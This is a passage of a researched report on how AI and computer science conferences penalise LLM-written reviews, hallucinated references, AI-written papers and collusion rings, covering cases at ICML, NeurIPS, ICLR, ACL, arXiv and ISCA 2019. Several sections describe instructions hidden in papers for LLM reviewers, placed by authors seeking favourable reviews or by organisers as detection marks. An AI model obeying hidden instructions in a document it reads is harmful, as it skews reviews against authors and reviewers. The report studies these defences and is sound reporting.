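- hiding instructions in a paper to win a favourable review from an LLM
- interfering with peer review, for example by colluding, declaring false conflicts of interest or trying to unmask reviewers

The chairs could therefore have rejected every paper that any of the 506 offenders wrote or co-wrote. They say they rejected only the papers for which an offender was the nominated reciprocal reviewer.

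A reviewer who neglects their duties puts their own papers at risk, but some offences carry a wider penalty. If a paper contains hidden instructions, or is what the chairs call AI slop, they may reject all the other papers by any of its authors. Agarwal and colleagues call these "cascading desk rejections" and warn that they apply to the leaders of research groups whether or not they knew about the abuse. If a student hides an instruction in a paper written with a professor who has ten other submissions, the chairs could reject all eleven papers, including work by students who have never met the offender.

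The chairs reasoned that group leaders should supervise the papers submitted under their names. This is sensible for the leaders, who take credit for every paper and are often the only people who can check them all. But the rule works by threatening a leader's other students, who have no say in how closely the leader supervises anyone.

### Co-authors who did nothing wrong

Even the narrower penalty that ICML imposed in March punished innocent co-authors, because machine learning papers usually have several authors and only one of them had broken the rule. The co-authors may have included a doctoral student whose only submission that year was rejected.

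These co-authors could not have prevented the breach. Reviews are confidential, so reviewers may not show their co-authors the papers they are reviewing. ICML also told only the reviewer which policy they had been assigned. A co-author could have reminded the nominee to follow the rules, but could not look up which rules applied or check whether the nominee followed them.

The standard reply is that each paper's authors nominate one of themselves to review in return for the reviews their paper receives. If that person cheats, the authors have not provided the reviewing they owe. ACL Rolling Review argues more broadly that reviewing is a mandatory part of research. On this view, anyone who agrees to be a co-author also accepts the reviewing duties that come with the paper.

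The reply is strongest where authors had a real choice of nominee. According to ICML's FAQ, reviewers had to have been a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers, so a student writing a first paper with one experienced supervisor could nominate only the supervisor. Authors could change their nominee through a correction form, but it closed long before anyone could know how the nominee would behave.

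In 2025 the organisers of EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, considered a way to let the affected papers proceed, apparently by removing the offending author's name. They and the publication ethics committee of their parent society concluded that this would breach the society's authorship guidelines. An author list is supposed to record who did the work, and removing a name as a punishment would make it false.

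A conference could instead bar the offender from submitting the following year. Future co-authors would know about the ban before they started a paper with the offender, and could wait or work with someone else. But the next year's chairs would have to enforce the ban, and it would take effect later than rejecting a current paper and probably frighten people less.

To give co-authors more warning, NeurIPS planned in 2026 to tell all of a paper's authors, soon after submission, which of them were also reviewers. ACL Rolling Review lets a nominated reviewer who has an emergency provide a qualified replacement, if they do so in time. These measures help when someone is ill or overworked, but they would have done little for the co-authors at ICML, where the breach was secret until the chairs announced the penalty.

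### From 19 papers at CVPR to 497 at ICML

CVPR, the leading conference on computer vision, adopted this penalty before ICML did. It announced for 2025 that program chairs could reject the papers of any reviewer whom an area chair flagged as "highly irresponsible". ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* reports that they rejected 19 papers that would otherwise have been accepted. These reviewers had abandoned their reviews or submitted extremely poor ones, some written by LLMs, according to a copy of the announcement in CSPaper's *CVPR 2025 implements strict rules against irresponsible reviewers*. The 19 were among more than 200 papers that the conference desk-rejected, according to Voxel51's *Opening Remarks from CVPR 2025*.

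Other conferences soon copied the rule. ICCV, another computer vision conference, made all of an offender's papers subject to the penalty and tried to define the offence. It classed one-sentence reviews, LLM-written reviews and reviews that ignored large parts of a paper as highly irresponsible, but exempted honest misunderstandings and disagreements with other reviewers. Without that exemption, the penalty would encourage people to write bland reviews that nobody could object to.

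At NeurIPS 2025 the chairs reserved the penalty for gross negligence, as Koniusz, Chen and colleagues explained in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*. Area chairs would flag a bad review, and the reviewer would be notified and have to fix it. The reviewer's papers might be rejected only if serious problems persisted and the program chairs confirmed them. This happened in 11 cases. The same initiative introduced the delay for late reviewers, which NeurIPS borrowed from the data mining conference KDD.

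EMNLP was harsher in 2025. According to Sylvia, who posts on a forum for computer science authors, it rejected 82 papers because at least one author of each had been an irresponsible reviewer. This figure is less certain than the others because it did not come from the organisers. The decision also caused confusion. The published rules had warned that offenders would "not be able to commit" their work to EMNLP, meaning they could not submit papers that ACL Rolling Review had already reviewed. The chairs later conceded that "desk rejection" would have been a clearer term.

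The jump to 497 rejections at ICML owes more to a different kind of evidence than to a harsher attitude. At CVPR and NeurIPS, an area chair had to notice a bad review, and the program chairs then had to decide whether it was bad enough to punish, which takes time and invites argument. At ICML the offence was any use of an LLM, however good the review, and software could search tens of thousands of reviews for it. People still checked every match, but they only had to establish why two phrases were in the review.

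Conferences have since extended the approach. CVPR kept its penalty in 2026 and applied it to late reviews as well as irresponsible ones. In 2025, ACM Multimedia had already listed a co-author's late or inadequate review among its grounds for desk rejection. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes a pilot for 2026 that covers area chairs, who may have to wait for reviews of their own papers if they fall behind. The NeurIPS main track handbook also lists desk rejection as a last resort against grossly negligent area chairs.

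### Hidden marks at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS adopted hidden marks a few months after ICML. For its 2026 main track, it planned an experiment in which reviewers could use an LLM supplied through OpenReview, but no other, on some of their papers and no LLM on the rest. The organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out, and some reviewers noticed.

The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports reactions to the prompts. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship reviewing depends on: "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects." Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. She called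 hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review, and thought reviewers get too much blame because their failures are the most visible.

Nihar Shah, the integrity chair who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it, and that people were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews. Shah helped design the method, so he is not a neutral judge of its popularity. Several respondents to the ICML survey praised the marks, though some of them also thought the technique "already obsolete".

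*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, suggests that a covert mark might be the most ethical defence against LLM reviews, because reviewers will avoid a trap they notice. A hidden instruction does not affect reviewers who never give the paper to an LLM, and it is less intrusive than alternatives such as monitoring what reviewers do on their computers.

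Auer at first rejected one of the papers he was reviewing because he thought its authors had planted the hidden prompt, which would have been a serious offence. He changed his mind only after finding a hidden prompt in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss the matter online. He worried that other reviewers might be rejecting papers for the same reason. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who reported the prompts not to penalise the papers, but this could help only authors whose reviewers reported them. Telling all reviewers that the conference might mark its PDFs would have protected more authors, though it would have made the marks less secret. Even at ICML, where most offenders could have learned about the marks before they submitted their reviews, the chairs caught 506 people.

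The committee declined to discuss the prompts in detail, to avoid making them less effective. NeurIPS sent out its decisions in September and appears not to have published how many reviewers the prompts caught or what penalties followed.

### Whether reviewing improved

No conference has yet shown that these penalties improve reviews. The ICML organisers came closest to testing this with a randomised experiment that they ran alongside the two policies. They took the papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, moved a random 10% to the conservative one, and compared the results.

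The policies made almost no difference to the papers' outcomes. ICML accepted 27.0% of the 1,686 papers in the conservative group and 26.5% of the 15,191 in the permissive group, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews in the permissive group were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. The organisers also randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who would accept either, and compared reviews of 940 papers that had reviewers under each policy. Scores and quality ratings were practically identical.

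Widespread disobedience does not fully explain this result. A statistical detector classed as human-written 48% of the reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban and 35% of those by the permissive group. Such detectors are fallible, but the gap suggests that the ban changed some people's behaviour, though many others ignored it. A stricter ban might have had more effect. The quality ratings came from area chairs' impressions, which may favour long and fluent reviews over accurate ones.

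The experiment weakens the argument that the penalties are justified because keeping LLMs out of reviewing leads to better decisions. But the conference had also promised human reviewers to authors who insisted on them, and the 506 offenders broke that promise. A conference may reasonably punish that even if the scores would have been the same.

It also tested the ban, not the penalty, because reviewers in both groups knew they could lose papers for breaking their policy. To isolate the effect of the penalty, the organisers would have to compare reviewers who had a paper at stake with similar reviewers who did not. ICML has records of both kinds of reviewer, although those with papers under review may differ from the others in experience and workload.

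There is less evidence from other venues. The NeurIPS chairs expected more timely and responsible reviews in 2025. NeurIPS later reported the 11 rejections but gave no measure of whether reviews had improved. It also described a new problem, in which some reviewers raised their scores simply to end a discussion with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private. Such reviewers are hard to penalise for neglect because they appear to have engaged with the authors. ACL Rolling Review adopted its penalties in May 2025, but in December it promised in its *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) to begin monitoring reviewing duties strictly, so its organisers evidently did not think these penalties had solved the problem.

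Reviewers who misused LLMs at ICML often blamed their workload. The conference aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers and allowed no reduced loads. When the survey asked what would help people write good reviews that were still their own, respondents most often wanted conferences to address workload. Some also suggested tougher penalties, including bans of several years.

In the survey, 609 reviewers explained why they had not used an LLM, and 62% of them mentioned complying with the policy, which is one sign that the rules had an effect. Some of these reviewers would have obeyed any rule they had agreed to, and others may have complied to protect their own papers, but the organisers did not ask about these motives.

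## Invented references and AI-written papers in 2025 and 2026

ICML used hidden marks to catch reviewers who had let an LLM do their work. Authors also use LLMs, to draft prose and compile bibliographies, and in 2025 and 2026 venues had to decide how to treat those who did so carelessly. The clearest sign of carelessness is a reference to a paper that does not exist. A chatbot asked for sources can invent one with plausible authors, title and journal, which researchers call a hallucinated reference. ICLR, ACL, NeurIPS and arXiv all dealt with hallucinated references within about a year, and their responses ranged from no penalty to a one-year ban.

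Few papers contain invented references, but the number is rising. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, collected several counts. One study, GhostCite (2026), examined 56,381 papers from leading AI and security venues between 2020 and 2025. It found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07% of them, with an increase of 80.9% in 2025. Carelessness probably explains many of these, since 41.5% of the 97 researchers in the GhostCite survey reported pasting reference data into their papers without checking it.

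An invented reference is good evidence because anyone can search for the cited paper. It almost certainly shows that the authors did not check their bibliography, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of their work. The venues disagreed mainly about how much to infer from an invented reference.

### Rejection before publication at ICLR and ACL

ICLR 2026 let authors use LLMs if they disclosed this and took responsibility for the output. It classed hallucinated references as a breach of its Code of Ethics, and announced during the review period that it was desk-rejecting any paper that contained them.

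The organisers looked for them with software that extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software wrongly flagged many references, including genuine papers whose titles the authors had translated into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and the program chairs then checked all of them again. According to ICLR's retrospective, at least three people examined each flagged paper, and authors could appeal.

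A small test by Tay shows why people had to check the flagged references. Tay ran 100 references from two AI search tools through an automatic checker, which flagged seven as suspicious. All seven referred to real works but had missing identifiers, altered titles or similar defects. ICLR's software may have been more accurate, but at the rate in Tay's test, a bibliography of 50 references would produce three or four false alarms, and a conference that relied on the software alone would reject nearly every paper.

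ICLR desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 valid submissions (4%) for hallucinated references and other breaches. The organisers wrote that hallucinated references partly explained why the rate was higher than in past years, but did not say how many papers they rejected for this reason.

ACL, the main annual conference on language technology, caught many of its cases much later, during the final check of papers it had already accepted for 2026. Its organisers found over 100 papers that cited non-existent work. Software flagged the citations, and senior organisers confirmed that the references did not exist. ACL then desk-rejected the papers, while acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans. The society's executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process, which seems to rule out a quick return to the programme.

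ACL's chairs could have accepted the papers on condition that the references were fixed, as NeurIPS has done with ethical problems. An author can usually correct a bad reference in minutes. But the chairs argued that a fabricated citation compromises the whole document and spreads when other people copy it. Their penalty was harsher than ICLR's because it took away an acceptance rather than the chance of one, and it wasted the reviewers' work. It may also deter people more effectively, since authors now know they can lose a paper even after it passes peer review.

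### References found after NeurIPS 2025

The discovery came even later at NeurIPS. Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, had searched more than 4,000 papers from the December 2025 conference and found hallucinated citations in at least 53. Some citations listed "John Smith" and "Jane Doe" as authors. Others were to real papers, but with altered titles or invented co-authors.

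GPTZero profits from attention to this problem, and ICLR has since hired it to check submissions. However, readers do not have to take its findings on trust, because its staff verified each flagged citation by hand and anyone can repeat the check.

The NeurIPS board replied that it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, and that working out the implications of the findings would take significantly more effort. It argued that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of LLMs, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". For instance, an author might have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference.

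NeurIPS appears to have retracted none of the papers and penalised none of their authors. The board was right that a bad reference does not refute a theorem or an experiment. Yet ICLR would have rejected all 53 papers under its 2026 rule, and ACL removed papers for the same fault weeks or months before publication. The consequences for an author depended heavily on when somebody checked the references. Publishers can still act later if the fault is bad enough. Tay mentions a machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references.

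### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv went furthest. On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, the computer scientist who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty in a thread on the social network X. Under the rule that Dietterich (2026) described, authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an LLM had generated. The examples were hallucinated references and leftover remarks from a chatbot, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the year is over, arXiv will take the author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

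This second stage may hurt machine learning researchers more than the first. An author who had to wait for a conference to accept a paper before posting the preprint would publish every result months later than competitors could.

Dietterich presented the ban as a clarification of existing rules. He told Nature that arXiv had already been penalising breaches of its code of conduct but had only recently standardised its sanctions for misuse of AI. He said it was publicising them to deter people. Tay points out that the details appeared on X and not on a formal arXiv page, which makes them less likely to deter authors who do not use X.

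arXiv gives no warning before a ban, according to heise online. A moderator must document the evidence, and The Next Web reports that a section chair must then confirm it. Authors can appeal, and Dietterich told Nature that moderators would consider the appeals. arXiv does not appear to have said publicly what an author would have to show or how long a decision would take.

The ban can cover every author of a paper. This is easier to defend than ICML's penalty for innocent co-authors, because anyone who puts their name to a paper can read its bibliography first. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that joint responsibility applies only to people who consented to be authors. Adding someone without their knowledge is itself serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the offender's institution. In physics, where a paper can have thousands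 of authors, arXiv would leave the main punishment to the research collaboration and might suspend only the person who posted the paper.

Sigurðsson also described more lenient terms for returning than those in Dietterich's thread. A suspended author can ask for reinstatement after the year. Depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv may require peer-reviewed work first, and it typically lifts this restriction after three such papers.

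It is unclear whether arXiv has banned anyone under the rule. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet, published a summary of an October report in Nature saying that arXiv had banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references. It gave no names or number. Dietterich announced the policy that same month, so this may be a loose description of the announcement. arXiv itself seems to have published no count.

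### Doubts about enforcement

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) collected reactions to arXiv's ban from specialists in research integrity. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed it as a measure against paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of papers, saying "We have a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms." Reese Richardson of Northwestern University supported the ban's aim but doubted that arXiv could enforce it. Thousands of manuscripts with invented references reach arXiv every year, and staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. Richardson argued that authors would have little reason to change their habits if arXiv pursued only a few cases.

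A rough calculation supports Richardson. arXiv received about 40,000 submissions in September 2026. If 1% of them had an invented reference, roughly the rate GhostCite found, moderators would face about 400 cases a month, most with several authors. arXiv has fewer than 300 moderators, all volunteers, who together already check about 1,000 papers a day.

arXiv may not need to catch everyone, however. The psychologist Brian Nosek told Nature of informal evidence that a small number of people generate much of the AI "slop", the common name for worthless machine-made text. If so, banning the worst offenders would remove many bad papers even if it frightened nobody else.

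A reader on X predicted that arXiv would punish unknown researchers and spare well-known ones. Dietterich accepted that arXiv's process could be biased. Software flags papers for scrutiny, and moderators, who may have their own biases, then decide what to do. He invited researchers to study the problem.

Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that uses AI to help with peer review, told Nature that a researcher banned from arXiv would carry on elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this did not justify letting them post on arXiv. His reply is reasonable for a venue protecting its own collection, but it implies that the ban can do little about research conduct in general unless other platforms act too.

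People also disagree about whether a year is too long. Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, quotes the economist Jim Miller, who compared an invented reference to driving slightly over the speed limit. Miller thought citing a real paper for something it does not say was much worse, because readers are less likely to notice. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, disagreed because he thought authors who do not check their references cannot be trusted to check their data. Dietterich makes the same inference. It seems a fair reason for closer scrutiny, but a weaker reason to exclude someone for a year after a single mistake. A US appeals court recently gave a shorter suspension, of six months, to two lawyers who had repeatedly filed briefs with invented cases.

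Invented references may not be available as evidence for long. Miller expects them to disappear within a few years or even months. Tay found that specialised search tools already almost never invent a reference, because ordinary code checks each citation against papers the tool has retrieved. The tools can still cite a real paper for a claim it does not support. As more authors adopt them, arXiv will find fewer invented references, but that will not mean authors have begun to read what they cite.

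### Position papers rejected on a detector's score

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field instead of reporting new results. For 2026 the track's chairs banned AI-written text, even if it was accurate. Authors could use AI in their research, but in the final paper only for copy-editing "or similar peripheral changes", and they had to attest that they had complied. NeurIPS (2026) argued that AI text may differ from what the authors meant, that it leaves reviewers to check it, and that it has little benefit for anyone when a paper consists mainly of argument.

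An author can break this rule without inventing any references, so the chairs used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram splits a paper into stretches of text (windows) and flags each window it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% means that Pangram flagged every window, which could happen even if people wrote part of the paper.

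273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100% with Pangram's usual windows of 250 to 350 words. One short AI-written passage might get a long window flagged, so the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words, and the share of submissions scoring 100% fell to 2.2%. The chairs then combined the scores with other information to set four thresholds.

| Decision | Pangram score | Further condition | Papers |
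|---|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Desk rejection | 80% or more | An author had another desk-rejected submission, or had submitted several single-author papers with at least one scoring this high | 79 |
| Desk rejection | 50% or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or made no declaration | 22 |
| Proof required | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

The first three groups make up the 178 desk rejections, 18.4% of all submissions. These authors could not normally appeal. The other 123 papers would also be rejected unless their authors proved by 15 June 2026 that they had complied. They had to supply an online version history and identify one draft from before they used AI and another from just after its most substantial edits. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs would consider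 equivalent evidence. NeurIPS appears not to have published how many of the 123 succeeded.

The chairs deliberately put the burden of proof on authors, arguing that the research community should not have to make fine distinctions between responsible and irresponsible heavy users of AI, and that heavy users should keep records. This is hard to reconcile with NeurIPS's 2024 integrity policy, under which the accused are presumed innocent. The burden is also hardest to meet for people the detector wrongly flagged. Someone who used no AI has no drafts from before and after using it, and may have written the paper in a program that keeps no history.

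### How far to trust the score

The chairs tested Pangram before they relied on it. None of 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, scored 50% or more. Those papers predate ChatGPT, so any high score would have been a mistake. The chairs also took ten passages from FAccT papers and had an LLM alter them in various ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones, such as proofreading. It never flagged a passage in which AI had written 20% or less.

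They cited audits that put Pangram's false positive rate, the share of human text it wrongly attributes to AI, below 0.1%. If that rate holds for whole papers, they should expect at most about one mistake among 969 submissions. Their own tests are consistent with this rate but cannot establish it. If Pangram wrongly gave 2% of human-written papers a high score, a test of 159 papers would still have about a 4% chance of showing no errors, yet Pangram would wrongly flag about 19 of the 969 submissions if all were human-written. The ten-passage test is weaker evidence, because a detector that wrongly flagged one passage in five would pass it about one time in nine.

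A false positive on one window would not get a paper rejected, because most of its windows had to be flagged. This protects authors well if the detector's errors are random, but much less if it reacts to a person's style, which would run through the whole paper. The same problem affects the threshold for authors with another rejected submission. If someone's natural prose resembles a chatbot's, two high scores are not independent evidence, yet the author could lose the right to appeal because of the second.

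Other venues were more cautious about detectors. ICLR ran them on its 2026 submissions but used the results only to decide which papers area chairs should examine, and acted only on concrete evidence such as a hallucinated reference. arXiv also uses detection software to find papers for people to check. Venues used detectors differently partly because their rules differed. ICLR allowed AI-written prose if authors disclosed it, so it could look for errors from careless use. The NeurIPS track prohibited AI-written prose, and style may be the only evidence that AI wrote a well-edited text.

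An author accused of inventing a reference can end the dispute by producing the paper, but an author has no equivalent way to disprove a detector score. Running Pangram again gives the same number, and nobody can tell from it who wrote the text. The chairs set high thresholds, so they were probably right about most of the 178 papers, but neither they nor the authors can identify the exceptions.

The case also offers some evidence about deterrence. Authors had read the rule, signed a statement that they had followed it, and risked rejection. Yet 42.7% of position papers scored at least 90% on Pangram's measure of AI writing, using the usual windows, compared with 9.3% of a sample from the track on evaluations and datasets. The two tracks are not strictly comparable, because position papers are mostly prose and easier to generate. Still, the rule seems to have restrained few authors, who did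 not expect anyone to enforce it. The 2027 submissions will be a better test, because their authors will know about the rejections.

### Limits on how much authors may submit

In the second half of 2026 arXiv and ICLR adopted measures that, unlike every penalty so far, don't require anybody to find and prove a fault. From 1 October arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Gault (2026) reported that submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that Dietterich blamed a fairly small group of authors whose many low-quality papers delayed everyone else's.

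The cap did not reduce total submissions at first. arXiv received a record 42,152 that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit on each person does little to reduce the total if more and more people submit. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland also pointed out that co-authors could take turns submitting. Sigurðsson admitted that the cap slowed good papers too.

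For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited each author to 20 submissions in total, and to one submission on which nobody qualifies as a reciprocal reviewer. The second limit mainly affects people who have not yet published at a major AI conference. ICLR said that machine learning was attracting newcomers faster than it could train reviewers, and that AI now lets people generate "paper-shaped objects" about subjects they do not understand.

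The figures from 2026 suggest that the limit on newcomers will matter far more. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers, and none had more than 20 accepted. But about 20% of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those, roughly 1,560 papers, came from authors with several such papers. If these authors had typically submitted two each, the new limit would have kept out nearly 800 papers, about as many as ICLR desk-rejected that year for all breaches combined.

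ICLR added that it had desk-rejected a quarter of the submissions that had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and had accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that had one. (A quarter would be about 980 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections in its retrospective. Perhaps the later figure includes papers rejected for their format, which the retrospective left out.) The organisers acknowledged that many of these papers were excellent. The limit applies regardless of quality, so it forces a newcomer with two careful papers to hold one back but doesn't stop another from submitting one worthless paper.

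The organisers acknowledged that the limit may also restrict established researchers from neighbouring fields, and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that earlier conferences rejected after poor reviews. They set the limit as high as 20 because junior members of large groups often cannot control which papers their supervisor joins as a co-author, and suddenly imposing a lower limit could have put those papers at risk.

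The limit also gives newcomers a reason to add a qualified reviewer as a coauthor even if that person contributed nothing to the paper. ICLR is watching for such gift authorships and has asked people to report them. It would have to prove who did the work before punishing one, which is harder than checking whether a reference exists.

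## Bans for collusion and manipulated reviews

Collusion is even harder to prove than gift authorship, and it has led to some of the longest bans in computer science. In a collusion ring, researchers arrange to favour one another's papers in review. In the best-documented case, at a computer architecture conference in 2019, findings were published about 20 months after the first complaints, and the harshest penalty was a 15-year ban. Machine learning conferences also have collusion rings, but their program chairs rarely have the means for such an inquiry.

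### How a ring works

In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Michael Littman described a collusion ring at an unnamed AI and machine learning conference. The members tell one another the titles of their submissions, although reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote what. They also hide their connections from the organisers, who would otherwise stop them from reviewing one another's papers.

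Next, they bid for one another's papers. Reviewers normally bid by looking through titles and abstracts and marking the papers they would like to review. Members who get the papers they want write glowing reviews and may privately lobby the area chair. According to Littman, colluders occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. Some also changed their names on the conference website during the discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

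Bids matter because the software that assigns papers uses them. It scores each pairing of a reviewer with a paper, mainly by how closely the paper resembles the reviewer's own work, then looks for the assignment with the highest total score. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, use a formula based on the one from NeurIPS 2016, in which a positive bid doubles the score. Reviewers give up nothing by bidding, and *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) points out that conferences do not check whether their interest is genuine.

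*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated collusion rings at conferences with up to 10,000 participants. When the software assigned papers at random among 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion, because members rarely received one another's work. When the software granted 30% of their bids on allies' papers, the figure rose to 71.0%. Adding reviewers makes collusion harder under random assignment, but bidding lets ring members review one another's papers at a conference of any size.

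The randomness of honest reviewing also helps colluders. Littman cites a 2014 NeurIPS experiment in which one committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that another had accepted. One friendly reviewer can therefore decide whether a borderline paper is accepted, and an undeserved acceptance does not stand out.

An author can also manipulate reviews without accomplices. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (2025) describes an investigation that found 94 fake reviewer profiles on OpenReview. In this scheme, a dishonest researcher signs up to review under a qualified colleague's name, gets assigned a paper they wrote themselves, and praises it. Some researchers created several fake reviewers to improve their chances. OpenReview had verified an email address for every fake profile, but this showed only that someone had access to the address.

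### Why one conference seldom has enough evidence

NeurIPS defines collusion as an "agreement or understanding" to raise or lower a paper's ratings for reasons other than merit. ICML also forbids tacit arrangements. Organisers cannot see private messages, and a suspicious pattern of bids or scores may have an innocent explanation. For example, people in a small field bid on one another's papers because few others understand them.

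Jecmen and colleagues tested whether software could find collusion rings from bids and authorship alone. They planted invented rings in two sets of bidding data, one from a real AI conference and one partly synthetic, and ran several fraud-detection algorithms on them. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. If the algorithm named ten people, about five would be colluders and five would be innocent. In one dataset, colluders who bid more cautiously got to review up to 30% of the papers by other members without any algorithm finding them.

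Review scores may reveal collusion better than bids do. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, remove a suspected group's reviews, recalculate which papers the conference would accept, and compare the change with the effect of removing random groups of the same size. The method detected rings with high sensitivity in data from ICLR 2021, but the researchers had simulated those rings. They also had to reconstruct who reviewed which papers, because ICLR does not reveal its reviewers' names. Even a perfect result would prove only that a group's reviews helped its members, not that the members had coordinated them.

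Littman reported no penalties in the machine learning case, although the program chairs had spent "countless hours" on it. He doubted that conferences could punish colluders without better ways to investigate them. He hoped that publicity would at least put social pressure on offenders and help junior researchers leave rings that their seniors had drawn them into.

### The ISCA 2019 case

Huixiang Chen, a doctoral student at the University of Florida, died by suicide on 13 June 2019, according to WUFT's *University of Florida Places Professor On Leave Amid Investigation Into Student’s Suicide* (2021). The International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA) had accepted a paper by Chen and his supervisor, Tao Li. WUFT's *University of Florida Professor Resigns Amid Investigations Into Student’s Suicide* (2021) reports that Chen left notes accusing Li of coercing him into submitting faulty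 data.

That month, computer architects asked the ACM and the IEEE, a large engineering society, to investigate. The societies' computer architecture groups, which sponsored ISCA, appointed a committee to examine how reviewers had handled the paper. The groups' chairs, Falsafi and Torrellas, announced in *Outcome of investigation on ISCA 2019 paper* that the committee had found "no evidence of misconduct as part of the paper review process". Critics called this a self-investigation. The chairs denied it in a second notice, *Information about the ISCA’19 investigation*, saying that representatives of the ACM and the IEEE had taken part throughout. However, two of the investigating committee's four members had been leading members of the ISCA program committee.

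In January 2020 an anonymous blogger posted confidential details of the review, including reviewers' comments. The ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021) calls this the first verifiable evidence of a breach. The ACM also learned of a witness whom nobody had interviewed. It set up a new committee with the IEEE, screened the members for conflicts of interest, and hired a law firm and professional investigators.

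The investigators contacted about 75 members of the program committee and interviewed roughly 20 people in depth. They summarised and translated hundreds of messages and posts, and carried out forensic analysis of several devices. This work took more than 800 hours between March and September 2020. They also invited the people implicated to explain themselves or supply evidence in their defence.

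On 29 October 2020 the ACM's Publications Board found "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the balance of probabilities, that several people had repeatedly shared reviewers' names and scores. They had also colluded to support a paper by having others draft messages for the conference's review system. An author had coerced a co-author who repeatedly doubted a paper's results into going ahead with it. The investigators also came across breaches of confidentiality at two other conferences. The committee suspected further wrongdoing and thought some people had not been candid, but could not prove this against particular individuals.

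The penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban on publishing with the ACM or reviewing for it. Some of those punished appealed to the ACM's president, who upheld every decision. The ACM also retracted the paper. At least one author had known or believed that it contained incorrect or falsified results, according to the retraction notice reproduced in Retraction Watch's *After grad student suicide, misconduct findings, university suspends professor* (2021).

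When the ACM announced the outcome in February 2021, it did not say whom it had punished or how many, which angered many computer scientists. A week later the university put Li on paid leave. He resigned in April, before the university had finished investigating. One inquiry had cleared him of abusive conduct towards his students, and another had found that he had destroyed documents.

The ACM made an exception to its secrecy that June, when its council revoked Li's membership. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, identifies him as the person who coerced Chen and announces that he is banned from ACM publications until 2036. According to the ACM, Li passed reviewers' names and scores to Chen and had him draft supportive comments, which Li then sent to reviewers. Two of the reviewers' posts in the discussion were comments Chen had written about his own paper. The ACM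 said it gave some details in the hope of preventing similar behaviour.

The two inquiries into the same paper reached opposite conclusions, largely because the second had leaked documents, private messages and paid investigators. A program chair at a machine learning conference who suspects a ring usually has no more to work with than the first committee did. NeurIPS's board can hire outside help under its 2024 policy, but it could hardly pay for 800 hours of work on every suspicious pair of reviewers.

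The case also shows how hard it is for the people who know most about a ring to report it. SIGARCH, the ACM's computer architecture group, complained in 2020 that the ACM's rules were slow, that they required accusers to identify themselves, and that they "preclude transparency". A student with evidence about a supervisor has good reason to stay anonymous. The second inquiry, however, set up anonymous tip lines.

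Conferences can also make collusion harder without proving that anyone colluded. In 2020, ISCA and ASPLOS, another architecture conference, assigned papers without letting reviewers bid on them. In 2021, AAAI, a large AI conference, stopped pairs of reviewers from reviewing each other's papers. Dropping bids can lower the quality of reviews, because reviewers tend to write better reviews of papers they asked for.

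### The leak at ICLR 2026

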